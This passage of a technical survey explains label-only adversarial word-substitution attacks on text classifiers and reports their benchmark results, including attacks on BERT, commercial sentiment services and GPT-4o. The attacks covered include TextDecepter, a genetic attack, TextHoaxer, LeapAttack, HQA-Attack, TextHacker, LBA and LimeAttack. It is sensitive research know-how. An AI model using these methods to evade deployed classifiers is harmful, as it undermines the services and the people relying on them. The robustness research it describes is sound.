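TextDecepter looks for boundary texts by combining whole sentences. It assumes that each sentence supports or opposes the label by some amount and that these amounts add up. An invented three-sentence version of the example review reads "The plot is thin. The acting is superb. It is moving." The sentences have sums of −1, +2 and +2, which total 3, so the text's label is positive.

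TextDecepter first submits each sentence separately. The classifier labels the sentence about the plot negative and the other two positive. The attack then joins all the opposing sentences, here just the one about the plot, and adds supporting sentences to form what Saxena calls aggregates. The aggregate "The plot is thin. The acting is superb." has a sum of 1, so it is positive but much closer to the boundary than the full text.

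Aggregates also rank the sentences. A sentence has level 1 importance if adding it to the opposing sentences restores the original label. Both supporting sentences have level 1 importance. If the sentence about the plot had a sum of −3, neither would restore the label alone, but adding both would give +1, so both would have level 2 importance. In general, a sentence has level *k* importance if the smallest combination that includes it and restores the label has *k* supporting sentences.

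TextDecepter ranks the words within the sentences by part of speech, without using queries. For sentiment, the ranking is based on the assumption that adjectives, adverbs and verbs matter more than nouns, pronouns, conjunctions and prepositions, and it puts adjectives ahead of adverbs. This would be a poor rule for sorting news by topic, where nouns often matter most.

For each word, the attack collects synonyms in much the same way as TextFooler. It accepts a synonym if it changes the label of at least one of three texts, in this order of preference:

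1. the whole text, which completes the attack;
2. the sentence that contains the word;
3. an aggregate that contains the sentence.

If several synonyms do equally well, TextDecepter takes the one that keeps the text closest to the original in meaning.

The table shows the sums for three synonyms of "superb", with the same weights as before: +2 for "excellent", +1 for "fine" and 0 for "grand". A sum above 0 means the label stays positive.

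| Synonym | Whole text | Sentence | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| "fine" | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| "grand" | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the whole text, all three synonyms produce the same label. In the aggregate, "fine" and "grand" both change the label, and "grand" also changes the label of the sentence alone, so TextDecepter prefers it. These labels let the attacker rank the synonyms from weakest to strongest without scores. Replacing "moving" with "stirring", which has a weight of 0, then lowers the sum of the whole text to −1 and completes the attack. Finally, TextDecepter restores each original word whose replacement isn't needed to keep the label changed, much as Lowd and Meek's search undoes changes.

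This method fails on the original example review because the review is a single sentence, so the sentence, the aggregate and the whole text are all the same. No single synonym changes the label, so TextDecepter has no basis for accepting any of them.

The ranking is also uninformative if all sentences support the label. With no opposing sentences to add to, every sentence produces the original label by itself and so has level 1 importance. In the worst case, TextDecepter has to try all 2^*n* − 1 combinations of *n* supporting sentences, which is 1,023 for ten sentences and more than a million for twenty.

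### Results and query counts

Saxena tested TextDecepter on 1,000 texts per dataset, using the target models that Jin and colleagues had released with TextFooler. Saxena also attacked Google's commercial language service, ignoring the scores it returns. The results below are for attacks that used only synonyms with the same broad part of speech as the original word, such as noun or verb.

| Target model and dataset | Accuracy before and after | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
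|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN, MR | 78.0% → 18.9% | 75.8% | 12.1% | 133 |
| WordLSTM, MR | 80.7% → 18.9% | 76.6% | 12.2% | 123 |
| BERT, MR | 90.4% → 42.3% | 53.2% | 15.6% | 190 |
| Google, MR | 76.4% → 16.6% | 78.3% | 11.8% | 127 |
| WordCNN, IMDB | 89.4% → 17.3% | 80.6% | 3.1% | 1,369 |
| WordLSTM, IMDB | 90.3% → 32.5% | 64.0% | 2.8% | 1,918 |
| BERT, IMDB | 88.3% → 30.9% | 65.0% | 2.1% | 1,720 |

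Despite Saxena's own definition, these success rates are shares of the original accuracy, as in most other papers.

TextDecepter used between 6 and 10 queries per word of text, which suggests that the exponential worst case was rare. It still needed more queries than TextFooler. Against BERT on IMDB, TextDecepter used 1,720 queries and TextFooler used 1,134. Against WordCNN, they used 1,369 and 524. Requiring a closer grammatical match, such as the same verb tense, left fewer synonyms to try. This reduced the queries against WordLSTM on IMDB from 1,918 to 1,651 and the success rate from 64.0% to 61.9%.

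The drop in success rate is clearest for WordLSTM on IMDB, where Saxena compares 64.0% for TextDecepter with 99.7% for TextFooler. There, TextDecepter changed 2.4% of the words and TextFooler changed 10.0%. Both percentages of changed words are uncertain, because Saxena's main results give 2.6% to 2.8% for TextDecepter, and Jin and colleagues report 5.1% for TextFooler. TextDecepter's percentage may also be lower partly because it failed on the more robust reviews.

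Using only labels, TextDecepter had a 78.3% success rate against Google's service on MR. Saxena lists rates of 67.3% for DeepWordBug and 86.9% for TextBugger, which both use scores. Some of the changes were small. For example, Google's label for "strange and beautiful film" went from positive to negative when "resplendent" replaced "beautiful".

To measure how much the aggregates contribute, Saxena ran a version that accepted a synonym only if it changed the label of the whole text. This version reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 63.2%, compared with 30.9% for the unrestricted attack. It changed about one word per review, or 0.6% of the words, because the first synonym it accepts ends the attack. That one synonym was enough to change the label of 28% of the correctly classified reviews, many of them long.

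The test does not separate the effect of the aggregates from that of the single sentences, because the restricted version used neither to choose synonyms. The result on MR is also puzzling. BERT's accuracy after the attack was 75.0% without aggregates and 42.4% with them, although most MR texts are short and a one-sentence text has no aggregate other than itself. Either many of the texts contained several sentences or the program split them differently.

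### Do sentence effects add up?

Saxena assumes, without testing it, that sentence effects are additive. Some texts break this assumption, such as "Everyone told me this was the best film of the year. They were wrong." The second sentence reverses the first, so adding a fixed effect for each sentence cannot describe how they combine.

Results on other tasks are mixed. *ContextCite* (2024) removed parts of the source texts that a language model used for summaries and answers, and predicted the effect on the model's output by adding up a fixed amount for each part. The predictions were broadly accurate on three datasets. Kang and colleagues did the same with sentences from Wikipedia articles, on questions that require facts from more than one sentence. For texts of 8 to 15 sentences, adding up sentence effects explained only 38% of the variation. Sentiment is probably closer to the *ContextCite*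 tasks, since a reader can often judge one sentence of a review without the others, but neither study tested sentences in a sentiment classifier.

Even if effects were additive, TextDecepter could misjudge them, because it infers whether a sentence favours a label from how the classifier labels that sentence alone. Suppose a classifier starts every sum at −1, and two sentences add 0.8 each. Either one alone gives −0.2 and a negative label, so TextDecepter counts both as opposing a positive label. Together they give +0.6, which is positive. A classifier that leans towards one label on short texts would regularly cause this error.

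When the assumption fails, TextDecepter ranks sentences wrongly and accepts synonyms that don't bring the full text closer to the boundary. These errors waste queries and cause some attacks to fail, but they can't produce a false success, because an attack counts as successful only when the label of the whole text changes.

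## Starting from a misclassified text and restoring words: from the 2021 genetic attack to LBA in 2026

Most label-only attacks published since 2021 replace words with random synonyms until the label changes, without ranking the words first. They then restore original words for as long as the text stays misclassified. Lowd and Meek's spammer could start from a message the filter already accepted, but an attacker who has to preserve a review's meaning must build a misclassified text out of synonyms.

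Suppose the attacker replaces all five content words of the example review to get "the story is slim but the performance is grand and stirring". "Slim" weighs −1, like "thin", and the other replacements weigh 0. The sum is −1, so the label is negative. The attacker then restores each original word separately.

| Restored word | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "plot" | −1 | negative |
| "thin" | −1 | negative |
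| "acting" | −1 | negative |
| "superb" | 1 | positive |
| "moving" | 1 | positive |

Five queries show that "superb" and "moving" are the influential words, because restoring either one brings back the positive label. The other three words can all be restored, which leaves "the plot is thin but the acting is grand and stirring". Restoring single words works here because the altered review is a boundary text, whereas deleting single words from the original review did not reveal which ones were influential.

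The random start does not always change the label. "Excellent" and "touching" have the same weights as the words they replace, so the label changes only if the attacker draws "fine" or "grand" for "superb" and also "stirring" for "moving". If every synonym is equally likely, the chance of this is one in three.

The result can also depend on the order in which the attacker restores words. Suppose a review has three favourable words of weight +2 and one unfavourable word of weight −3, and the attacker has replaced all three favourable words with words of weight 0. The sum is −3. Restoring one favourable word raises it to −1, so that word can stay, but restoring a second raises it to +1 and changes the label back. Whichever word the attacker restores first therefore seems not to affect the label, although it has the same weight as each of the other two.

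### The 2021 genetic attack

The attack by Maheshwary and colleagues has three stages. The first picks 30% of the positions at random, leaving out stop words, and replaces the words there one at a time. Each replacement is a random choice from the word's 50 nearest synonyms with the same part of speech. The attack queries the target model after every replacement and ends this stage when the label changes.

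The second stage tries restoring each replaced word separately and records which restorations leave the text misclassified. It sorts these restorations by how similar the resulting text is to the original, then applies them cumulatively in that order until the next one would bring back the correct label.

The third stage looks for the misclassified text that is most similar to the original:

maximise Sim(X, X′) subject to *f*(X′) ≠ *f*(X).

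The attacker computes the similarity with a sentence encoder, which requires no queries to the target model. The search can therefore optimize a numerical score even though the target model returns only a label. The attacker uses that label only to check whether a candidate is still misclassified.

The search is a genetic algorithm whose basic operation, mutation, works on one replaced word. It first tries the original word. If that brings back the correct label, it tries every synonym and keeps the one that makes the text most similar to the original while leaving it misclassified. In "the acting is grand and stirring", mutating "grand" rules out "superb" and "excellent" because both make the label positive. "Fine" raises the sum only to 0, so the label stays negative, and the attack keeps "fine" if the encoder rates the result as closer to the original.

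The attack builds a first population of up to 30 texts by mutating each replaced word separately. In each of up to 100 rounds, it draws two parents from the population and combines them 29 times, taking the word at each position from either parent at random. It discards combinations that are correctly classified or less similar to the original than the best text so far, and mutates the others again. A text's chance of being drawn as a parent is proportional to e raised to the power of its similarity to the original, so a text with a similarity of 0.9 is only 1.22 times as likely to be drawn as one with a similarity of 0.7.

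Maheshwary and colleagues measured what the stages contribute when attacking BERT on IMDB.

| Stages used | Words changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Random start only | 20.1% | 0.60 |
| Random start and restoration | 6.0% | 0.80 |
| Random start and genetic search | 4.2% | 0.81 |
| All three | 3.1% | 0.89 |

Restoration takes at most two queries per replaced word and removes most of the unnecessary changes. The genetic search can restore words by itself, but was at least five times slower without the restoration stage.

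### Why it beat TextFooler

The genetic attack did better than TextFooler against BERT on all five classification datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy after TextFooler | Accuracy after genetic attack | Words changed by TextFooler | Words changed by genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 11.5% | 7.4% | 16.7% | 10.7% |
| AG News | 12.5% | 5.8% | 22.0% | 12.2% |
| Yahoo | 18.2% | 8.0% | 17.7% | 4.5% |
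| Yelp | 6.6% | 5.2% | 13.9% | 6.4% |
| IMDB | 13.6% | 1.1% | 6.1% | 3.1% |

The genetic attack changes fewer words than TextFooler despite getting less information from the target model. TextFooler goes through its list of words once and never reverses a replacement, so a word changed early stays changed even if the change turns out to be unnecessary. The genetic attack keeps revisiting its choices, which probably explains most of the difference.

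TextFooler also rejects synonyms that change the sentence's meaning too much, while the genetic attack maximises similarity to the original without requiring a minimum. The genetic attack's altered MR texts had an average similarity of only 0.67. Without its similarity filter, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on MR to 6.2%, compared with 7.4% for the genetic attack. The filter alone could therefore explain the genetic attack's higher success rate on this dataset.

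The third difference is the number of queries. Maheshwary and colleagues report no query counts, but their settings imply an upper limit. An IMDB review has about 13 replaced words left after restoration. The attack may mutate each position 25 times, with up to 51 queries each time, which makes 16,575 queries. Checking 29 combinations in each of 100 rounds adds another 2,900. The maximum is about 19,500, compared with TextFooler's average of 1,134. Most runs should need far fewer, because many words have fewer than 50 usable synonyms and the attack stops mutating a word once it has restored it.

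Later tests suggest that the attack does need many queries. *TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao and colleagues, 2022) reports that, with a budget of 1,000 queries, the attack changed 14.5% of the words in MR reviews, compared with 10.7% in the original paper. Part of this gap arises because the original paper left out texts with more than 25% of their words changed.

### Three attempts to use fewer queries

TextHoaxer replaces the population of 30 texts with a single text. It represents the changes as a matrix with one row per word, where row **p**ᵢ is the difference between the vectors of the replacement and the original word. It then tries to minimise

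−Sim(X, X′) + 0.1 Σ‖**p**ᵢ‖² + 0.1 Σ|γᵢ|,

where γᵢ is the size of the change at position *i*. The second term favours close synonyms and the third favours leaving words unchanged. At each step, the attack shifts the whole matrix in a random direction, converts the result into actual synonyms and checks that the text is still misclassified. If the new text is more similar to the original, it moves the matrix in that direction, and otherwise in the opposite direction. This estimates a gradient, but it is the gradient of the sentence similarity and not of the target model. Ye and colleagues also ran TextFooler's method with labels only, from the same random start and with the same 1,000 queries. It changed 16.3% of the words on MR, compared with 11.9% for TextHoaxer.

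Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *LeapAttack*, estimate a direction from the target model's labels instead. The attack first restores words to get close to the decision boundary. For each word that is still replaced, it tries *k* random synonyms and records μ = 1 if the text stays misclassified and μ = −1 if the correct label returns. The estimated gradient is

**g** = 1/(*k* − 1) · Σ (μₗ − μ̄) **d**ₗ,

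where **d**ₗ is the vector from the current word to synonym *l* and μ̄ is the average of the μ values. In "the acting is grand and stirring", trying "excellent" gives −1 and trying "fine" gives +1, so **g** points towards "fine" and away from "excellent". The attack then picks the synonym that lies most nearly in this direction. If all the synonyms give the same label, every μₗ − μ̄ is zero and the attacker learns nothing, which is why the text has to be near the boundary first.

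*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) improved the restoration stage. Earlier attacks decide the order of restoration once per round, although every restored word changes how much restoring the others would help. HQA-Attack recalculates the order after each restoration, which takes at worst *n*(*n* + 1)/2 queries for *n* replaced words, or 210 for 20 words. To improve the remaining replacements, it tries five random synonyms for each and keeps the best one that leaves the text misclassified. It then uses sentence similarity to estimate which direction from that synonym leads closer to the original meaning, so it rarely has to test every synonym.

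Liu and colleagues compared the share of words that the four attacks changed when attacking BERT with 1,000 queries.

| Dataset | Genetic attack | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 14.5% | 11.9% | 14.6% | 11.1% |
| AG News | 17.8% | 15.8% | 16.1% | 11.0% |
| Yelp | 10.4% | 9.6% | 9.9% | 6.8% |
| IMDB | 5.6% | 5.2% | 5.0% | 3.6% |

Most of HQA-Attack's advantage comes from restoring original words. Against WordCNN on IMDB, the random start changed 31.0% of the words. Restoring words and then choosing replacements at random reduced this to 3.9%, and the full method reduced it to 3.3%. Without the restoration stage, the method changed 17.2% of the words.

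It is less clear whether TextHoaxer's gradient step is better than a genetic search. In the tests in *SSPAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the genetic attack changed fewer words than TextHoaxer on AG News (13.3% against 15.4%) and IMDB (3.4% against 4.9%), the reverse of their ranking in the table. SSPAttack uses no gradient. It finds one synonym that keeps the text misclassified, then tests only synonyms close to it, starting with those nearest to the original word. It changed 10.6% of the words on MR and 2.5% on IMDB.

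All these attacks begin with the same random replacements, which determine whether an attack succeeds. The later stages only improve a text that is already misclassified. In the comparison above, all four attacks reduced BERT's accuracy on MR to 1.0%. The success rate therefore doesn't measure how well one of these attacks finds influential words, and the share of words changed is a better basis for comparison. A bad start can also leave a text that is hard to improve, which is one reason *LimeAttack* (2023) works from the original text.

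### TextHacker: word importance from label changes

The attacks so far make little use of the labels from earlier queries. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *TextHacker* that these labels carry information about the words. Replacing a few words in a correctly classified text rarely changes its label, but doing so in a misclassified text often restores the correct one. An attacker who starts from a misclassified text therefore gets more varied labels and can work out which words caused them.

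TextHacker keeps a table with a weight for every candidate word at every position, all starting at 0. In each step, it changes up to five of the replaced words, either to the original or to another synonym, and queries the target model. It updates the weights at each position it has just changed:

- If the text stays misclassified, the new word gains 0.5 and the old word loses 1.
- If the correct label returns, the new word loses 0.5 and the old word gains 1.

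The weight of a position is the sum of its words' weights. It falls by 0.5 when a change there leaves the text misclassified, and rises by 0.5 when a change brings back the correct label. The attack is more likely to pick positions with low weights for the next change, because it can probably restore the original words there.

Suppose the attack changes "slim" back to "thin" in the altered example review. The label stays negative, so the weight of that position becomes −0.5. Changing "grand" to "excellent" then makes the label positive, so the attack rejects the change and the weight of that position becomes +0.5. The chance of picking a position is proportional to 1 − σ(*W*), where *W* is its weight and σ is the logistic function. This gives 0.62 for the first position and 0.38 for the second.

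When several words change at once, they all receive the same adjustment. A harmless word that changes together with "grand" therefore looks influential too, and only further queries can correct the error.

Yu and colleagues allowed each attack 2,000 queries, four synonyms per word and changes to at most 25% of the words. Against BERT on IMDB, TextHacker succeeded on 81.5% of texts and changed 3.4% of the words. Without its learned weights for word importance, it succeeded on 79.6% and changed 6.2%, so learning them raised the success rate only slightly but nearly halved the number of changes. The genetic attack succeeded on 77.0% and changed 4.8%.

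In this test, TextHacker also beat two score-based attacks, which succeeded on 50.9% and 60.3% of the reviews. This is weak evidence about the value of scores, because both attacks use large populations and run out of queries. When Yu and colleagues reduced the population from 30 texts to four, the weaker attack's success rate rose to 88.2%, although it then changed 9.4% of the words.

The evidence that the learned weights match the true influence of words comes from a few examples. Yu and colleagues drew heat maps of TextHacker's weights next to the changes in BERT's score, and the most important words were the same in both. They do not report how often this happens across a dataset. A test on Amazon's sentiment service used only 20 IMDB reviews. TextHacker succeeded on 75% of them, and the genetic attack and TextHoaxer each succeeded on 65%, a difference of two reviews.

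*SGFL-Attack* (Qiu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) likewise rewards or penalises words according to the labels the classifier predicts after a replacement. It combines this feedback with word vectors to estimate which words matter, and stores the texts it has submitted so that it never queries the same one twice.

### LBA: choosing which texts to submit

LBA, the attack by Guo and colleagues, uses the labels from past queries to decide which altered texts to query next. It also begins by replacing words at random and restoring some of the originals. It then repeatedly picks one of the positions changed at the start and proposes a random synonym for it. Unlike TextFooler, it can return to any of these positions any number of times, so it can revise early choices.

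Before submitting the new text, the attack calculates an acceptance rate:

α = min(1, [π(new) · *g*(new → current)] / [π(current) · *g*(current → new)]).

The attack submits the text if α exceeds a random number between 0 and a fixed limit β. Otherwise, it rejects the text without using a query. This rule comes from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard way to sample from a distribution that is too complicated to sample directly. Here the distribution should favour texts that are misclassified and close to the original. Because the threshold is random, the attack sometimes tries texts that look unpromising.

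The function π is the product of two parts, A and Q. The first estimates how likely a change at position *j* is to produce a wrong label:

A = e^(*c*ⱼ) / Σₜ e^(*c*ₜ).

The count *c*ⱼ is the number of times position *j* has been among the changes that produced a wrong label earlier in the attack. With counts of 4, 2 and 0 for three positions, A is 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so a small lead in the count gives a position a much larger A. A position can gain counts even if changing its word has no effect, as long as the text is misclassified for other reasons. The attack restores original words after each success, which should limit this.

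The second part measures quality:

Q = 0.25 S + 0.50 R + 0.15 G + 0.10 P.

S is the similarity to the original, R is how far the share of changed words has fallen since the random start, and G is 1 if the new text adds no grammatical errors and 0 otherwise. P is based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. As printed, P rises with perplexity, which would reward less fluent texts, so the formula may contain a sign error.

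The *g* terms have little effect. Their ratio is e^(S(current) − S(new)), so a rise in similarity from 0.80 to 0.85 multiplies the acceptance rate by about 0.95.

Guo and colleagues tested the two parts separately on BERT and MR. Using both parts instead of Q alone raised the share of submitted texts that were misclassified from 21.8% to 28.8% and lowered the share of words changed from 16.6% to 14.0%. They give the budget as 100 queries, but the results for the full method are identical to their main results for 50 queries.

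These percentages also show why it helps to start from a misclassified text. If 28.8% of the classifier's answers are the wrong label and the attacker cannot predict which, each answer provides about 0.87 bits of information, compared with 0.08 bits for an answer that is 99% predictable.

### Labels against scores with equal budgets

Guo and colleagues gave the same query budgets to TextFooler and five label-only attacks: the genetic attack, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack, HQA-Attack and LBA. The budgets include the queries for the random start. The five label-only attacks share one random start, so they have the same success rate. The results are for BERT.

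| Dataset and budget | TextFooler success | Label-only success | Words changed by TextFooler | Words changed by LBA | Words changed by genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, 50 queries | 13.7% | 90.7% | 11.4% | 14.0% | 31.0% |
| MR, 100 queries | 51.9% | 93.6% | 13.9% | 12.4% | 27.2% |
| MR, 150 queries | 73.2% | 94.6% | 14.9% | 12.1% | 24.1% |
| Yelp, 200 queries | 32.2% | 97.1% | 7.7% | 8.2% | 34.2% |
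| Yelp, 600 queries | 80.1% | 99.6% | 8.3% | 6.6% | 20.2% |
| IMDB, 400 queries | 40.3% | 87.3% | 3.1% | 4.2% | 22.9% |
| IMDB, 1,000 queries | 75.0% | 93.3% | 5.4% | 3.7% | 18.8% |

When limited to 50 queries on MR, TextFooler uses about 21 to rank the words, which leaves fewer than 30 for trying synonyms. Trying synonyms for a single word can use up all of these. The random start can use far fewer queries to replace every content word in a 20-word review, leaving some for restoring words.

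At the smallest budgets, TextFooler changes fewer words than LBA, but its average covers only the few, mostly easy texts on which it succeeds. At the largest budgets, LBA succeeds more often and changes fewer words. The other label-only attacks change more words. With 50 queries on MR, TextHoaxer changed 21.6% of the words, LeapAttack 23.6% and HQA-Attack 25.2%.

TextFooler trails the label-only attacks by less against weaker models. With 150 queries on MR, it succeeded on 96.1% of texts against WordCNN, compared with 98.1% for the label-only attacks. TextBugger, which also uses scores, did better than TextFooler against BERT with 50 queries on MR but succeeded on only 32.6% of texts.

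Access to scores can never make the best available attack worse, because an attacker who sees them can ignore them and run LBA. Such an attacker could also begin with random replacements and use the scores to choose which words to restore. The comparison shows only that TextFooler uses its queries badly when it has few of them, and that an attacker without scores can do better than it does.

Guo and colleagues also attacked large language models, with 50 queries per text on MR and 200 on Yelp. Against GPT-4o, the label-only attacks succeeded on 71.7% of MR texts and 50.7% of Yelp reviews. LBA changed 19.8% of the words on MR and 22.3% on Yelp, while the other attacks changed between 31% and 35%. Even LBA's changes amount to about 34 words in a Yelp review, which a reader would probably notice. The test included no score-based attack, so it does not show how much scores would have helped.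 The exact target is also unclear, because the version name in the paper belongs to a smaller text-to-speech model, GPT-4o mini TTS.

### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to classify texts that had fooled BERT at the smallest budgets, to check whether the original labels still applied. They also asked GPT-4o whether it could fully understand each text.

| Dataset | Original texts classified correctly | LBA's texts given the original label | Genetic attack's texts given the original label | LBA's texts fully understood |
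|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 91.5% | 66.2% | 60.6% | 38.0% |
| AG News | 89.4% | 87.4% | 79.0% | 15.5% |
| Yelp | 98.4% | 94.7% | 92.6% | 32.4% |
| IMDB | 93.3% | 91.9% | 61.0% | 68.0% |

LBA's changes hardly affected GPT-4o's labels on the three datasets with longer texts, but on MR the share fell by 25 percentage points. An MR text has about 20 words, and two or three of them may express the whole opinion. LBA changes about nine words in an IMDB review, but a reader can still tell from the other 200 or so whether the film was good.

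Altered texts can fool GPT-4o too, so its errors do not prove that the meaning changed. But people had similar difficulties. The ten volunteers who judged LeapAttack's texts gave the original label to 70.4% of LBA's MR texts and 90.6% of its IMDB texts, this time with budgets of 100 and 700 queries. Guo and colleagues do not report how often the volunteers classified the original reviews correctly, so some of the errors on MR may come from reviews that were already ambiguous.

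Other groups found better results on MR. The table shows how often volunteers chose the original label. The budgets for the second and third tests are those of the papers' main experiments.

| Test | Queries | Genetic attack | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack | Newest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 100 | 62.8% | 66.0% | 67.5% | 65.2% | 70.4% (LBA) |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,000 | 82.6% | 84.8% | 84.0% | 87.4% | – |
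| Yu and colleagues | 2,000 | 79.0% | 81.5% | – | – | 84.5% (TextHacker) |

HQA-Attack's two results on MR differ by 22 percentage points. The difference in query budgets probably explains much of this gap, because extra queries let an attack restore more words and find closer synonyms. On IMDB, where the two groups used similar budgets of 700 and 1,000 queries, volunteers chose the original label for 88.3% and 88.6% of HQA-Attack's texts. But each group used at most 50 texts per dataset and had different volunteers, so some of the gap on MR may be chance.

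Keeping the label is also a weak requirement. In one restaurant review, LBA replaced "notch" in "top notch" with "buttocks" and "prompt" with "expeditious", and the language model LLaMA 2 then labelled the review negative. A reader would still recognise the review as favourable but would notice that something was wrong with it.

These results allow a rough correction of the success rates. With 100 queries on MR, LBA fools BERT on 93.6% of texts, and people still choose the original label for about 70.4% of those, which leaves 66% of texts on which BERT is wrong and people are right. TextFooler fools BERT on only 51.9%, so its corrected rate would be lower even if people classified all its altered texts correctly. The same calculation for IMDB with 700 queries gives 80% for LBA and at most 66% for TextFooler.

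With 150 queries on MR, either LBA or TextFooler could have the higher corrected rate. If people still choose the original label for 70.4% of LBA's texts, its corrected rate is 67%, while TextFooler's uncorrected rate is 73.2%. TextFooler's corrected rate would be higher if people chose the original label for more than 91% of its texts. Guo and colleagues did not test whether they do, and Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler often changes the meaning too. An attack that sees only labels can therefore fool BERT with few queries, but on short texts close to a third of its apparent successes may be reviews whose sentiment it has changed or obscured.

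## Inferring influential words from randomly masked texts: LimeAttack and PivotAttack

Attacks that start from a misclassified text learn which words matter only after changing many of them. LimeAttack and PivotAttack start from the original text and look for the influential words first, as TextFooler does. Deleting one word rarely changes the label, so they mask many words at random and record the label of each masked copy. The attacker can learn little about a word from one copy, but across many copies it can compare how often the label stays the same when the word is kept and when it is masked, and use these frequencies in place of the missing confidence scores.

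### Averaging labels over random masks

Suppose an attacker makes copies of the example review, masking each word with probability one half, and a masked word has weight 0. A copy is labeled positive if it still contains "superb" or "moving", because either one outweighs "thin". If both are masked, the sum is 0 or −1 and the label is negative.

| Word | Chance of "positive" with the word | Chance without it | Difference |
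|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "moving" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "thin" | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Any other word | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

"Thin" appears to have no effect, although deleting it raised the score from 0.953 to 0.982, because it lowers the sum by 1 but never takes it from above 0 to 0 or below. Averaging labels can reveal a word's influence only if the word sometimes changes the label.

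The attacker has to estimate the differences from a limited number of copies. With *n* copies, the typical random error is about √(0.5/*n*) for "superb" and √(0.75/*n*) for a word with no effect. With 50 copies, these errors are 0.10 and 0.12, and the chance that any of the nine other words outranks "superb" or "moving" is about 1%. With 11 copies, the errors are 0.21 and 0.26, and each of the nine has roughly a 7% chance of outranking "superb".

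Fifty queries is far more than the 12 an attacker needs with scores, or the 11 that binary search needed on this review. But binary search can go wrong on short fragments. When the review ended with "today", it picked out that word, which is nearly irrelevant. Random masks give "today" a difference of only 0.125, compared with 0.375 for "superb" and "moving", because "today" changes the label only in copies that contain none of "superb", "moving" and "thin".

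Random masks work well here because the labels are hard to predict. Three quarters of the copies are positive, so each label provides 0.81 bits of information out of a possible 1. Random masks are much less informative for a review with ten favourable words, any of which is enough for a positive label. Masking half of the words removes all ten in only one copy out of 1,024, so 50 queries would almost certainly all return "positive". Masking 90% of the words removes all ten in about 35% of copies, but then the attacker learns how words affect the labels of tiny fragments, which may differ from how they affect the label of the full review.

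### LIME with labels only

LimeAttack takes its method of ranking words from LIME. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME to show people why a classifier made a particular prediction. In one example, a classifier distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject.

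LIME fits a linear model *g* that predicts the classifier's output from the words a masked copy contains:

*g*(*z*) = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ*z*ᵢ,

where *z*ᵢ is 1 if the copy contains word *i* and 0 if not. It chooses the coefficients θ to minimise

Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(θ).

Here *f*(*z*) is the classifier's output for a copy, π(*z*) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and Ω(θ) penalises models that use many words. The coefficient θᵢ measures how important word *i* is. Ribeiro and colleagues allow *f* to be either a probability or a yes/no indicator of the class, so the method also works for an attacker who sees only labels.

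Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out what the coefficients mean in the standard LIME program. The program removes a random number of words from each copy of the text, so some copies lose one word and others lose nearly all. With the default settings, a copy missing half its words has a weight of 0.50, and one missing 90% has a weight of 0.02. If all copies counted equally, a word's coefficient would be roughly proportional to the average output for copies containing that word minus the corresponding average for the other words.

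They tested this on a rule that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gave these three words clearly positive coefficients, the largest for "food", and all other words coefficients near zero. The example review also follows an either/or rule, and in a long text their formulas would give "superb" and "moving" coefficients of about 0.5 each.

Those tests used 5,000 masked copies per run, the program's default. The number of copies the proof requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so its guarantee doesn't apply at the budgets of most attacks. Even with many copies, one word's coefficient changed sign when Mardaoui and Garreau varied how quickly the weights fall with distance. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in fitting LIME's model.

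### How LimeAttack uses the ranking

LimeAttack submits only as many masked copies as the text has words, 11 for the example review. The linear model has 12 coefficients, one for each word plus the constant θ₀, so 11 labels cannot determine them all. Even with the original text's label as a twelfth, there are no extra labels to average out chance.

More sophisticated models do not solve this problem. *LimeAttack* also tested replacing the linear model with a decision tree or with SHAP, another method for dividing a prediction among the words. With 100 queries against WordCNN on MR, the success rates were 49.9% for LIME, 49.7% for SHAP and 50.1% for the decision tree. With 2,000 queries, SHAP and the decision tree were about two percentage points ahead of LIME, so they seem to need more labels to do better.

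After ranking the words, LimeAttack skips stop words and replaces the others in order of importance, trying up to 50 synonyms for each. It uses beam search, carrying several partly altered texts forward instead of one. If no synonym changes the label, it keeps about ten texts, of which a third are the most similar to the original, a third are the least similar, and the rest are chosen at random. This variety is useful because the attacker can't tell from the labels which texts have moved closer to the decision boundary.

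Suppose the ranking correctly puts "superb" and "moving" first. Replacing "superb" with "excellent", "fine" or "grand" leaves the label positive, and LimeAttack keeps all three versions. It then tries "touching" and "stirring" in each. "Stirring" changes the label in the versions with "fine" and "grand", where the sums are 0 and −1. This takes at most 20 queries, nine for the synonyms and 11 for the masked copies, compared with 17 for TextFooler. The beam makes up for not knowing that "grand" was the best choice, but it takes many queries when words have many synonyms. With ten texts in the beam and 50 synonyms, the second word alone can take 500 queries.

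### LimeAttack's results

*LimeAttack* counts an attack as successful only if it changes less than 10% of the words, which allows one change in an 18-word MR review. The table compares LimeAttack's success rates at 100 queries with the best result from the genetic attack, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and TextHacker.

| Dataset | WordCNN: LimeAttack | WordCNN: best earlier attack | BERT: LimeAttack | BERT: best earlier attack |
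|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 49.9% | 49.4% | 29.2% | 27.0% |
| SST-2 | 42.8% | 40.0% | 27.8% | 26.1% |
| AG News | 20.9% | 20.5% | 14.6% | 13.7% |
| Yahoo | 43.7% | 41.8% | 37.4% | 36.3% |

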